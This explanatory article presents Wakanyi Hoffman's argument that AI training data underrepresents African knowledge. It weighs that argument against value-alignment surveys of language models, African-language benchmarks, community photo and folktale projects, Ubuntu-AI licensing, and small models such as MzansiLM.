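# Wakanyi Hoffman on African indigenous knowledge and inclusive AI design

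## Who Hoffman is, and her claim that AI learns from a narrow part of the world

Wakanyi Hoffman, also known as Wakanyi Macharia-Hoffman, is a Kenyan writer, educator and scholar of African indigenous knowledge who works on artificial intelligence at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. She focuses on whose knowledge AI systems learn. A system such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns the patterns of language from an enormous body of text, called its training data, and uses them to produce new text. Hoffman argues that this training data comes mostly from Western publishing and media, so the output reflects one part of the world but looks like a view of the whole. She wants African communities to decide what such systems learn about them, to help build the systems, and to retire them when the work is done. She has made most of these claims in interviews and talks,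 so they come with few references and some imprecise numbers.

### From Kenyan newsrooms to an AI lab

In *Guest spotlight*, a written interview with the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, Hoffman says she began as a journalist in Kenya, working at two of the country's oldest mainstream newspapers and then briefly at a magazine that criticised the government. She kept trying to get little-known communities into the paper, but it kept running political stories instead. In the Academy's accompanying podcast episode, *Building inclusive AI*, she says she first asked whose stories get in, and whose do not, while working there. She learned that editors chose to leave communities out, and that the money behind a newspaper influenced their choices.

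She found the same gap at University College London, where she took a master's in development education and global learning. She says people there discussed global education without mentioning any other way of knowing the world. In her thesis, she proposed bringing indigenous knowledge into global education systems, according to The New Institute's profile *Wakanyi Hoffman*. The profile also lists her 2021 article on indigenous data in humanitarian work, which she wrote before chatbots became everyday news.

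Hoffman was a fellow in the programme on conceptions of human flourishing at The New Institute, a research institute in Hamburg. She still held the fellowship in May 2024, judging by the date on HKW's *Wakanyi Hoffman* (2024). Her group studied the non-material conditions of a good life, and she focused on African ethics. AI became a mainstream topic during this work, and she began applying African ethics to it. She told CanvasRebel, an interview site, that the fellowship led to her invitation to Utrecht's Inclusive AI Lab.

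Her title at the lab seems to have changed about once a year. The University of Colorado's 2025 speaker biography, *Wakanyi Hoffman*, describes her as a PhD researcher and lead researcher for sustainable African AI systems. Some time after August 2025, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy introduced her as head of research on sustainable African AI innovation. By 19 March 2026 she was co-director, according to that day's episode of The Samuele Tini Show, a business podcast.

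Ubuntu, the ethic she brought with her, comes from southern Africa, though Hoffman treats it as pan-African. In this ethic, one becomes a person through relations with others. Hoffman translates the word as "being human" and describes it as a measure of someone's good standing in a community. Rennie Naidoo, in Wits University's *Can Ubuntu survive the age of AI?* (2026), gives the common English rendering, "I am because we are", and emphasizes what people owe one another. Critics of the idea include the African feminist scholars whose objections appear in the University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025).

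An indigenous knowledge system is the knowledge that a people has built up and passed down over generations, often by word of mouth. A language model learns from files, so it can't learn a story that elders only tell aloud until somebody records it. Hoffman's African Folktales Project, an online collection of traditional stories, started as her attempt to record such stories for her own children.

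### The Inclusive AI Lab

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist with two decades of research on technology users in the Global South, co-founded the lab, according to her page at Utrecht University. "Global South" is the usual name for Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions outside the rich West, though Hoffman prefers "Global Majority". Arora leads the lab with Laura Herman, head of AI research at the software company Adobe. The lab wants to involve industry, and its collaborators include KPMG, General Electric and the design firm IDEO, as well as the watchdog AlgorithmWatch. One of Hoffman's colleagues works with Adobe on the problem of stock photographs that misrepresent people.

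Utrecht University's *Inclusive AI* describes the mission as helping to build AI data, tools and services around the needs of "chronically neglected user communities", above all in the Global South. The reasoning is close to Hoffman's. Training data come largely from societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD, in psychologists' shorthand), while 90 per cent of the world's young people live in the Global South. The page gives no figures for what the training data contain.

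The lab launched on 8 October 2024, alongside Arora's book *From Pessimism to Promise*. Utrecht University's *Event Recap* lists the lab's four initial research clusters: Marianna Capasso on cross-cultural AI ethics, Weijie Huang on gender, AI and gaming in China, Lucie Chateau on making creative AI more diverse, and Hoffman on AI applications based on Ubuntu.

Arora told the audience that "pessimism is a privilege". She argued that people in wealthy, stable countries are free to dwell on the risks of AI, while much of the world sees it as a means of opportunity, innovation and survival. Hoffman instead stresses that "not every problem requires a technological solution", and for her ethical AI means building what is needed. She is also less interested in inviting more people to the table than in finding out who stayed away and why. The two views are compatible, since Arora is describing what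 young users hope for and Hoffman is asking whether a particular tool should exist. In practice, though, they would probably lead a project in different directions, Arora's towards meeting unmet demand and Hoffman's towards sometimes building nothing.

Bruce Mutsvairo, on the launch panel, raised a difficulty for both of them. He warned that governments in semi-authoritarian states, such as Uganda, can control digital tools to exert power. Even a tool that local people wanted and helped design could end up serving such a government.

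### The argument, and a concession

Hoffman argues that few scholars in the Global South get their work into the journals, newspapers and broadcasters that have a worldwide audience. AI developers then train their systems on what those outlets have published, which she describes as "Western, modern knowledge systems" that leave out indigenous knowledge and even ordinary local knowledge. Because these sources are already seen as global, the systems' output is too. She says the systems take in "what appears to be a global perspective", which she considers narrow and colonial.

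Colonial institutions once described colonised people from the outside, and AI now does the same. Hoffman calls the resulting harm a "double colonial experience". She mentions synthetic film voices with a supposedly African accent that no African has. She also worries about AI tutors. She thinks schools in Africa still teach a colonial view of the world, and that a tutor trained on the same material could pass it on to each child individually. She thinks everyone else faces a version of the same risk, which is losing their identities and their own knowledge to one technology.

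She then concedes that "we're all biased", including herself and others from marginalised groups, because people see the world as they know it. She has some sympathy for engineers who build the world as they see it. It follows that an African-built model would have its own slant and that no model would be neutral, which Hoffman accepts. She asks instead for participation, meaning that people describe themselves and have somewhere to dispute the description. Participation is harder to measure than accuracy, and the available measurements test her diagnosis much better than her remedy.

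### Whose values the models express

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), by Tao and colleagues, set the pattern for later work. The researchers used ten questions from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine national opinion surveys, to place 107 countries and territories on a map of values. One axis separates traditional from secular values, and the other measures self-expression, which includes tolerance of foreigners, gender equality and acceptance of different sexual orientations. They then asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the same questions. When the researchers named no country, the models' answers placed them closest to the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, and furthest from the group labelled "African-Islamic".

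That is roughly what Hoffman would predict. All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they varied on the other axis, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average. The lean was therefore mainly in values such as tolerance and gender equality. A model that moved to the average of a more traditional country would score better on this map but might serve some of that country's minorities worse. Hoffman, whose newspaper work focused on people at the margins, might not want that.

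Those models are now outdated. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They compared the models' answers to 101 World Values Survey questions with those of people in thirteen countries, three of them African (Egypt, Morocco and Kenya). They scored the gap between a model's answer and the human answers from 0 (a match) to 1. They measured this gap first for a plain question in English, then after changing the prompt in four ways: asking in the local language, stating the user's country, telling the model to answer as a person from that country, and asking it to predict what such a person would say.

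| Model | Gap for a plain English question | Gap closed by local language | By stating the user's country | By role-play | By prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | about 0.34 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0.31 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 0.36 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | about 0.32 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

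A minus sign means the answers moved away from the human ones. Even the best result, for GPT-5.4 and Gemini under prediction, closes only about a fifth of the gap. Some of the remaining gap could never close, because the team compared a single answer from the model with a spread of human opinion, which no single answer can match.

The last column complicates the simplest reading of Hoffman's argument. Kenya was among the countries where prediction helped most consistently. If a model can forecast Kenyan answers better when asked to, its training data contained something about Kenyan opinion. With GPT-5.4, the ordinary user gets little of that benefit. Stating the user's country shifted the model's answers by 0.166 on average, on the same scale from 0 to 1, but closed the gap by only 0.007. At least part of the problem therefore lies in the models' default behaviour, which extra African data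 alone might not change. The Kenyan sample is also favourable, because it covers only people interviewed in English and so leaves out most of the communities Hoffman talks about.

Researchers disagree about how much the language of a question affects a model's answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also used the World Values Survey and reported that models match opinion in only a few countries, but that the language of the question can steer them strongly towards a particular country's views. Wedgwood and colleagues also saw answers shift with language, but for three of their four models the shift was, on average, slightly in the wrong direction.

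Missing data may be only part of the reason for the default. Tao and colleagues suggest that human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model accordingly, may have pushed GPT-3.5-turbo towards secular values. Some of the slant would then come from the choice of raters. However, a result in *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) fits Hoffman's emphasis on sources. Of eight models tested against six countries, five came closest to the United States, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were further from China than any of the others. A developer's home country evidently does not determine whose values its model expresses, but this result can't separate the effect of shared text from that of shared training practices.

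The same work offers the most direct comparison between an older and a newer model. GPT-4 came reasonably close to every country in the test except the United States, while GPT-5 came close only to the United States. I would be cautious about this result because none of the six countries is African, and Tao and colleagues placed GPT-4 rather differently using their own questions.

​

People mostly ask chatbots for advice rather than giving them survey questions, and Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested advice in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* He gave three models ten family and work dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, and had two other models score the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). In the Nigerian set, the advice scored 4.17 when the prompt was in English and named no country. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the score to about 3.8,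 which is still well on the individualist side. An error toward individualism is the relevant one for an ethic built on relations with others. The headline figure, a gap of 1.85 points between the advice and Nigerian values, is much less trustworthy because it relies on a survey score that puts Nigeria at the very bottom of the scale on divorce. Every Nigerian respondent would have to have given the same extreme answer to produce that score.

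### Languages and access

The link between data and performance is easier to see in language. AfroBench tests models on 15 tasks across 64 African languages, according to *AfriqueLLM* (2026). Those languages are a small share of the ones spoken on the continent, but far more than most tests include. A lighter version keeps seven tasks: mathematics, general knowledge, logical inference, reading comprehension, translation, recognising what a speaker wants, and sorting texts by topic.

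The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) used the lighter version to test several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, in 14 languages. Every model did better in English than on average in the African languages, but the gap varied by task and language. Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. Translation, which requires a model to write the language as well as read it, was harder. The report links the differences to how much material exists in each language.

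This is the best support for the middle of Hoffman's argument, that models are weak where little has been published. It also limits the claim, because some large African languages have nearly caught up on an easy task. Both named models are several generations old by December 2026, so the results don't show how much of the remaining gap the newest systems have closed. Even a model fluent in Swahili could give the same advice it gives in English.

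Some people are missing from the record because they are not online at all. Hoffman puts the share of people in sub-Saharan Africa without access to "digital tools, or digital technology, or even the internet" at more than 65 per cent, "or maybe even 80%". She said this in passing and named no source. Her estimate also combines kinds of access that need separate counts, since a farmer with a basic phone has a digital tool but may never have used the internet. It is best taken as a rough indication that a majority lacks some form of access.

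Hoffman sees a larger divide in who can afford to build large language models. She says running one costs so much that nobody in Africa can build one today without money from outside the continent. African developers can adapt a model from Silicon Valley, but they inherit its biases and remain, in her words, "at the behest of someone sitting in San Francisco".

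## Stock photographs and folktales: changing what AI learns from

Most African developers lack the resources to build a large model, but changing what existing models learn from costs far less. People chose the pictures and text in the training data, and others can add to them. Hoffman's colleagues have tried this with photographs. Hoffman has spent years on a collection of African folktales, which could in principle serve the same purpose.

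### How a photo library shapes an image generator

Hoffman gave the Humanitarian Leadership Academy the example of pictures of children in Kenya. She said the pictures humanitarian workers see don't represent the children she knows, and that only "a very small percentage" look that way. The pictures shape how outsiders imagine people in the Global South and who gets to speak for those children.

An image generator can pick up the same skew during training, when it learns from millions of captioned pictures which shapes, colours and settings tend to go with which words. Suppose a library holds 100 pictures captioned "child in Kenya", and 80 of them show a barefoot child in a poor village. A generator that matched those proportions would draw the village about four times in five. Many generators would draw it even more often, because developers tune them to follow the prompt closely, which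 favours the most typical picture. Someone who asks for a Kenyan child doing homework in a Nairobi flat may well get one, but few people will think to be that specific.

Adobe both sells stock photographs and makes an image generator, Firefly. In *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI*, the company acknowledges that the technology can amplify bias, including bias in its datasets.

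One way to reduce the bias is to change the prompts and keep the same training images. Li (2024), in a set of Adobe slides, compares two image models by the skin colour, gender and age of the people they draw, and proposes adding variety at the prompt stage, with different strategies for different regions. Typically, the software fills in details that the user left out, so that a request for "a doctor" produces people of various ages and skin colours. This is quick because the model doesn't need retraining, but it only varies what the developer thought to vary. For example, a generator could balance the gender and skin tone of the Kenyan children it draws and still put all of them in the same village.

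### Women at work in India

The lab's approach was to make new pictures, and the best-documented case comes from India. *Open doesn't mean equal*, by Gupta and Arora, describes a project to add pictures to the Creative Commons, a system of licences that let people reuse others' work for free. Siddhi Gupta, the lab's field lead in India, also teaches at a design school in Bangalore. One of her students had complained that a paid image library held few pictures of well-to-do Indians, much the same gap that Hoffman sees in pictures of Kenya.

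Gupta and Arora say they worked with the "equity product team of a design company", which they don't name. It was almost certainly Adobe, because Arora's CV lists a consultancy for Adobe's equity product team from 2022 to 2025. That work included datasets on "Women at Work" in rural, urban and disabled communities in India.

For the part on disability, the lab worked with Enable India, a large organisation for disabled people. The company had asked for "authenticity", which is hard to photograph when many disabilities are invisible. The researchers asked working women to photograph a day in their lives, including their colleagues and tools. The women then helped choose the pictures that represented them best. Kritika, who is 37 and uses a wheelchair, wanted to look focused on her work, but looking happy there mattered more to her. Riya, a 21-year-old design intern with a hearing impairment,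 preferred a picture of two-way communication to one of somebody talking at her.

The women also wrote prompts for AI image generators. They rarely described themselves with labels such as "hearing impaired" and concentrated on getting their features, clothes, expressions and surroundings right. This finding is useful to designers of such tools because stock libraries usually file pictures by those labels.

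It was harder to decide whether the pictures should show aids such as wheelchairs. Some of the women relied on an aid, others no longer used theirs, and a few had unpleasant memories of one. All of them still wanted aids in the pictures, because they thought disabled women should be more visible at work. A woman who poses with an aid she has given up is making a political choice about her image, and the picture is a less accurate record of her day. Gupta and Arora accept this and conclude that disabled people themselves should decide, which is the kind of participation Hoffman asks for.

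Utrecht University's recap of a lab workshop in June 2025 describes a seven-step co-creation process that closely resembles the Indian project. It starts with selecting people in the community and finding facilitators, moves on to making and choosing the material, and ends with asking what people aspire to and exhibiting the result.

According to her CV, Arora's consultancy delivered the datasets and advised Adobe on user experience and fair use. Neither the CV nor the article gives the number of women or pictures, and neither reports any effect on an AI model. Researchers could test for an effect by training or adjusting a generator with and without the new pictures, then comparing the results of a prompt for a woman at work. Judging by Li's slides, Adobe appears to have the tools for most of this.

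"Debiasing Data for Creative AI", which Adobe funded in 2024–25, is hard to separate from the consultancy. Gupta and Arora treat the disability work as part of a larger debiasing project, while the CV lists the two under different headings. Arora's other listed project for Adobe covered Brazil and India. None of these accounts mentions new photographs of Kenyan children, so Hoffman's example still illustrates the problem rather than the lab's solution.

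### Creative data justice, and who pays for it

Arora sets out the theory behind this work in *Creative data justice* (2024). She argues that AI gives societies a chance to reconsider who and what counts as creative, and that they should recognise the contributions of cultures in the Global South. She offers a framework for examining creative labour, creative rights and learning together. For the Indian photographs, labour would include the women's work in taking and choosing the pictures, and rights would include who may reuse them and on what terms. She also wants indigenous systems of care to counter the use of efficiency and utility as measures of value.

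Chateau, Arora and Herman (2025), in *Cross-cultural approaches to creative media content in the age of AI*, develop this into six concepts: recognition, resituate, remix, resistance, regenerate or repair, and reimagine. They intend these to provoke new ways of thinking about creative work. The concepts are probably helpful at the start of a project, but less so at the end, when somebody has to decide whether a company treated its contributors fairly, because they set no standard that a company could fail.

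Herman, the third author, is Adobe's head of AI research. Besides the Adobe money, Arora's CV lists Google funding in 2025 for research on gender and AI safety in the Global South, and European Union funding for a project on fairness. The CV gives no amounts.

Hoffman has warned about this sort of closeness in humanitarian work, where she fears that companies will bring their need for profit and recreate the problems the work is meant to solve. The commercial interests of a few, she says, "should not dictate how the majority shape their world". But she also likes it when technologists, business people, officials and academics meet, so she isn't asking researchers to avoid companies altogether.

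There is a good argument for taking Adobe's money, because Adobe controls a large photo library and an image generator, and a project with its product team has a better chance of changing either one than an outside critic does. Better pictures of Indian women also help Adobe sell to Indian customers, so the company and the women both benefit from them. Their interests differ on payment, the right to withdraw a picture, and whether to build the tool at all. Gupta and Arora don't say whether anybody paid the women. Nothing in the record shows that Adobe or Google steered a result, but there is also no published measurement that could have embarrassed a sponsor.

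### The African Folktales Project

Hoffman started her own collection because, she told CanvasRebel, she found hardly any children's books by African authors for children of African descent when she had her first child. The stories she recorded for her family later became a free resource for teachers and parents. Her son, then twelve, handled the technology and music for a podcast version, Folktale Fridays.

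Life & Soul Magazine's *African Folktales Project* (2022) describes how the project collects tales from indigenous communities in Africa, keeps each tale's characters and moral, and gives it a modern setting. Hoffman also uses tales from outside her own people. In Awakin's *Call Nuggets* (2021), she speaks of borrowing a Zimbabwean story from "whoever the last storyteller was", then reimagining it while hoping to tell it as it was originally told.

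Those two aims can conflict. The Maasai of Kenya tell a story called The Lost Child, about a girl who gets lost in the Loita Forest, and used it to warn children against wandering too far in alone. According to VAWH Productions' podcast *Folktale Fridays*, its version, The Legend of the Enchanted Forest, challenges children to learn about the biodiversity around them. A Nigerian tale about how the sun and moon came to live in the sky, once a warning about playing with fire, now includes the warning signs of climate change. According to the podcast's description, the tales have been "edited and re-written to align with culturally-acceptable global values".

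This is reasonable for a children's podcast, and storytellers have always changed stories to suit the occasion, but it is a problem for training data. A model trained on The Legend of the Enchanted Forest would learn a modern environmental lesson in a Maasai setting, without the practical warning that made the story useful. Hoffman criticises AI for absorbing a supposedly global view, but her retellings bring in some of that view by choice. A second collection of the tales as elders tell them, in their own languages, would help. She has suggested something similar, an open-source system that captures stories in the original languages.

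The global values come mainly from the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which are targets for 2030 that range from ending poverty to protecting the climate. The notes to Tini's 2026 podcast episode with Hoffman mention 17 folktales mapped to the 17 goals. The pairing is not one to one. The Legend of the Six Unusual Friends, from West Africa, covers three goals (peace and justice, gender equality, and partnership), and The Legend of the First Female Hunter, from Lesotho, also covers gender equality.

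Hoffman built a curriculum from the tales for teachers certified to teach about climate change, most of them at graduate level. She is also working with teachers across Africa on a curriculum based on African knowledge. She calls teachers "the modern-day wisdom keepers". According to Tini's notes, the tales are reshaping education for more than 21,000 teachers worldwide, but no other account of the project gives this figure. It is unclear from the notes whether those teachers took a course, downloaded a story or joined a network that circulates the tales, so the figure is a claim about reach and doesn't show what pupils learned.

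The curriculum is also Hoffman's answer to AI tutors. She expects them to pass on colonial content, and she doubts that they can fit a lesson to an African child's language and culture. A teacher knows where the children come from and which of them lack books or food. Hoffman asked the Academy's listeners to imagine an AI system that teachers develop and run, with that knowledge built in.

There is no evidence that anyone has trained an AI system on the African Folktales Project. A company may have copied the tales along with the rest of the web, but they would have had little effect on its model. Seventeen stories of 1,500 words each come to about 25,000 words, and developers train large models on trillions. The collection could be more useful as a reference for an AI tutor to consult when a child asks about the Loita Forest. Somebody would then have to decide whether the tutor's developer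 may use it.

### Who gives permission

Hoffman thinks communities should decide who gets access to their stories, so they needn't wait for anyone to grant them access to AI. She calls storytelling "our most complex technology", which makes everybody a technologist. By this she means that ChatGPT couldn't exist without the stories people have shared online. She argues that companies would lose their profits if they lost their data, while people would still have their stories.

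Hoffman is right that the models depend on what people have written, but it is more doubtful that this gives people bargaining power. A company that has already copied a story keeps the copy if the teller changes her mind, and one person's refusal has almost no effect on it. She also says in the same interview that there is "no way to really opt out of this technology", because posts and messages all end up feeding AI systems. (Her example of WhatsApp messages is a poor one, because end-to-end encryption keeps the company from reading personal chats.) If nobody can opt out, communities don't yet have the choice she describes, so her claim works better as a demand for the right to choose.

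Hoffman uses "data workers" for people who supply this material without pay. In Kenya the term usually refers more narrowly to people paid to prepare data for AI companies. Joan Kinyua, whom the AI Now Institute interviewed before the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, leads an association of these workers, known as data labellers. Labellers can bargain with an employer over wages and hours, but someone who posts a family story on Facebook has no employer, wage or set hours. Calling both groups workers hides how differently they would have to organise.

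Hoffman had a standard for borrowing stories before she applied it to AI. She told Awakin in 2021 that a storyteller should honour a story's source, have the blessing of the people it came from, and let them tell it themselves where possible. An AI company that copies a website does none of this. The standard is also hard for her own collection to meet, since the podcast's descriptions credit a country or a people but no individual teller. Many tales have no obvious owner who could give a blessing, and Hoffman herself says that stories travelled with nomadic peoples across what are now borders.

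Saide's *Writing African stories for African children* describes African folklore as perhaps the oldest open educational resource, because storytellers wanted their audiences to learn from it. Hoffman's decision to share her collection openly is in that spirit, but sharing a story openly also makes it harder to refuse it to an AI company. At a workshop in July 2025, covered in CIPIT's *Whose Words, Whose Rights?*, lawyers and AI researchers discussed how open licences often fail to prevent extraction once African language data leave their community. A panel the month before, summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025), raised the same concern about CC0, a licence under which the owner gives up nearly all rights. The Indian photographs have the same problem if they went into the Creative Commons as planned, because Adobe's competitors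 could use them as freely as Adobe.

### Ubuntu-AI, a platform that charges for access

In *Interim Report for Ubuntu-AI* (2023), Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues describe an "AI double bind" in which people who keep their work offline become invisible in what AI produces, while people who share it give up any claim to own it. When the team asked an AI-driven website for sample questions about African art, almost all the questions it gave were about Europe, such as when African art began to influence Picasso.

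Ron Eglash and Audrey Bennett, professors at the University of Michigan, set up Ubuntu-AI as an alternative. It has no connection with Hoffman's lab. OpenAI paid for it through a programme that chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). OpenAI had wanted the public to deliberate on matters such as which questions an AI should refuse. Eglash says he and Bennett proposed to democratise the economics of AI instead, and OpenAI agreed.

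Artists and designers upload pictures of their work and explain how and why they made it. Local organisations check that contributors are genuine. Each picture links to a place where the work is on sale, and visitors can negotiate a price for the object or for a licence to train AI on the image. Any AI company that wants the whole collection has to pay into a fund for the contributors. Contributors also write questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as which plants make the dyes for Ghana's adinkra cloth, and the team planned to use these to test models.

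The team planned to distribute $40,000 of the OpenAI grant by lottery, at $1,000 a week for 40 weeks, because equal shares would be too small to be worth sending if 40,000 contributors got a dollar each. The platform attracted about 400 contributors from seven countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana, according to Stamps School of Art & Design's *Ubuntu-AI*, so equal shares would have been about $100 each, enough to be well worth sending. A later web version of the report, *Ubuntu-AI* (2023), does not mention the lottery and says the team paid artisans more than $40,000 in total for taking part. It is unclear whether the lottery ever ran.

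The money did reach African artists, while the published accounts of the other two projects do not show that any did. However, it came from a research grant, and none of the accounts names an AI company that paid for the collection. Contributors tried a prototype tool that suggests products to make from scraps of material. The team used one licensed artwork to turn a photograph of a partner in Detroit into a portrait in the artist's style. It later planned joint products with Detroit workshops, partly because shipping goods from Africa took much of the profit. In the web version, contributors could comment on one another's work but not yet govern the platform, and contributor ownership was still only planned.

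Unlike Hoffman, the team kept its data closed and made only the code open. This gives them something to sell, though the pictures are on public display and a company could probably copy them without asking. The platform also cannot make anyone buy, so an artist could join, refuse to work for nothing and remain as absent from the big models' training data as before.

The licensing model also suits crafts better than folktales. A basket has a maker who can set a price and be paid. The Lost Child has no single author, so a Maasai grandmother who licensed it would be selling a story her neighbours also tell.

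## Small language models built with communities and meant to be retired

Hoffman proposed her most concrete design in an October 2025 interview with the Humanitarian Leadership Academy. A community that would rather not license its stories to an AI company could use them to build its own small language model. People start by naming a problem and asking whether it needs AI at all, since she thinks analogue tools are sometimes better. If it does, they build a model for that problem only, using their own language and data, and delete it once they have solved the problem.

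Her first precedent is the housing in the indigenous community where her mother grew up. People built their huts from local materials, so if bad weather destroyed one, they lost little and could rebuild it with what was around them. She heard about the second from a friend who worked with students in California. One group made an AI app to help them revise, then deleted it and its data when the revision period ended. Hoffman would do the same in humanitarian work. She reckons a typical UN project lasts three to five years, and thinks its AI system should end when the project does.

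She is also concerned about natural resources. In northern Kenya, where she did research among the Samburu, she saw the Ewaso Nyiro river reduced to a stream because farms upstream take its water. She expects data centres to take such water next, for cooling. A small model needs much less energy, and she mentions a group that built one out of a container and could run it on solar power.

### What makes a model small

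A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a device has to hold them in memory to run the model. There is no agreed limit for "small", but the term usually covers models of up to a few billion parameters. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. Since 8 bits make a byte, a model with 1 billion parameters then needs

1,000,000,000 × 16 ÷ 8 = 2,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 gigabytes (GB).

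Developers can also round each parameter to one of 16 levels, which takes only 4 bits and reduces the total to 0.5 GB but makes the model somewhat less accurate. A cheap phone might have 4 GB of memory, and its operating system and other apps could easily use half of that. The 16-bit version would barely fit, while the 4-bit version would leave room for the text the model is processing. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 35 GB even at 4 bits, far more than an ordinary phone has.

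A model that fits on a phone can work without an internet connection. In *Weaving the digital web*, Ryakitimbo describes a guide to such "offline AI" tools by Wakoma, an organisation that wrote it for places with poor or no connections. In *AI is not Africa's savior*, Okolo (2025) considers it infeasible to build a large model for every African language and thinks small models on phones may be more useful. Like Hoffman, she objects to treating AI as the answer to every problem.

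### MzansiLM, a model for eleven languages

The University of Cape Town's MzansiLM illustrates what a small model can do with scarce text. Lombard, Mawere and colleagues built it from scratch for all eleven of South Africa's official written languages and described it in *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026). It has 125 million parameters, which take up a quarter of a gigabyte at 16 bits. South Africa's National Research Foundation helped fund the work, partly through a programme with the telecoms company Telkom.

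The team collected 3.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from public sources, mainly web pages. About 84 per cent was in Afrikaans or English. IsiNdebele, the first language of more than a million South Africans, supplied 818,549 tokens, or 0.02 per cent. The team tried limiting Afrikaans and English to a quarter each, but the model did worse on their tests, so they went back to the original mixture. Many communities would have even less text to work with. *Not lost in translation* (African Business, 2026) cites a survey that found AI models supported fewer than 2 per cent of African languages.

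After its initial training, MzansiLM could do very little. The team then fine-tuned it by continuing the training on examples of a particular task. With 3,859 examples, it learned to turn short lists of facts into isiXhosa sentences. It scored 20.65 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the wording matches human sentences. Aya, a model with about a hundred times as many parameters, scored 8.9. When the team fine-tuned MzansiLM on all the tasks together, it scored zero on this task.

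This supports Hoffman's idea of one small model for one problem. But each problem needs its own examples, often thousands, and someone in the community would have to write or check them.

The table gives MzansiLM's best fine-tuned or prompted results in isiXhosa beside three other models, on scales where 100 is perfect.

| Task in isiXhosa | MzansiLM (125 million parameters) | AfriBERTa (126 million) | AfroXLMR-large (550 million) | Llama (70 billion) |
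|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | 78.5 | 87.0 | 97.3 | 68.4 |
| Finding names in a text | 48.4 | 85.0 | 89.9 | 8.2 |
| Recognising what a user wants | about 1 | 94.4 | 96.9 | 34.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 29.4 | – | – | 41.3 |
| Mathematical word problems | 2.4 | – | – | 18.8 |

MzansiLM's wins over Llama, Meta's open model, are less impressive than they look because MzansiLM had trained on thousands of examples of those tasks, while Llama was given only instructions and at most a few examples. The Llama versions tested also date from 2024. On reading comprehension, MzansiLM scored close to the 25 or so that guessing would get.

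AfriBERTa is almost exactly the same size as MzansiLM and was also trained from scratch on African languages, yet it does far better on all three tasks it was tested on. It is an encoder, a type of model built to read and label text rather than write it. Small size therefore need not stop a community from sorting flood reports by type and place, provided it picks the right kind of model. Size is still an obstacle for the AI system Hoffman imagines teachers running, because that system would have to explain things and answer children's questions. Nothing in these results suggests that a model as small as MzansiLM could do that.

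UCT News' *UCT researchers build multilingual AI system for SA's official languages* (2026) presents the model as a significant step for the millions of people whom mainstream tools serve badly. Lombard and colleagues more modestly offer it as a baseline for other researchers. They built it from existing public text, without asking a community to name a problem, so their work tests the technical half of Hoffman's proposal but not the participatory half.

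### Starting from somebody else's model

The obvious way to get a better model is to continue training a large company's open model on local text. Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Take the Train* because training a large model from scratch is beyond many African developers, and they cite Sunbird AI in Uganda as an example. AfroXLMR was also made this way, from Meta's XLM-R. It beats AfriBERTa on all three tasks in the table, although its larger size may account for some of the lead.

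Hoffman's objection that adapted models leave Africans dependent on San Francisco is weaker for an open model. Once a community has downloaded it, the company can't switch it off or raise the price, and a small enough version can run offline indefinitely. The company still sets the licence and decides whether to release a better version. Her objection about inherited bias still applies, because the community didn't choose the original training data and may be unable to inspect it. Extra training in isiXhosa might improve a model's grammar without making its advice less individualist.

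Some African companies build models that communities could adapt instead. Vambo AI, a South African startup, trained its 1.5-billion-parameter model MORENA from scratch for 12 African languages as well as English and French, according to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026). A community that adapted MORENA would depend on a company in South Africa instead of one in California. That may be an improvement, but both companies would still be outsiders to a village in northern Kenya.

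### Could Africa build a large model with its own money?

Hoffman called building a large model in Africa without outside money "virtually impossible". Africa has about a fifth of the world's people but 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026). Manouan and colleagues cite an estimate that 5 per cent of the continent's AI practitioners have the computing power they need. The estimate is based on data on up to 11,000 members of Zindi, an African network of data scientists.

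They also compare African supercomputers with single Nvidia machines. Morocco's Toubkal originally ran at 3.15 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second), while one Nvidia machine from 2024 runs at 72 or more. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Nvidia quotes speeds for the less precise arithmetic that AI uses, and upgrades have probably raised Toubkal's speed to about 60 petaflops.

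Africa's computing capacity has grown since Hoffman spoke. Cassava Technologies, owned by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, now has more than 2,000 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, in Cape Town. Bannier (2026) reports in *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* that the company hopes to have 40,000 across Africa by 2030. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, and Manouan and colleagues assume this took three months. The same job would take two years on 2,000 similar chips and leave no room for other customers, and the Cape Town site is already full.

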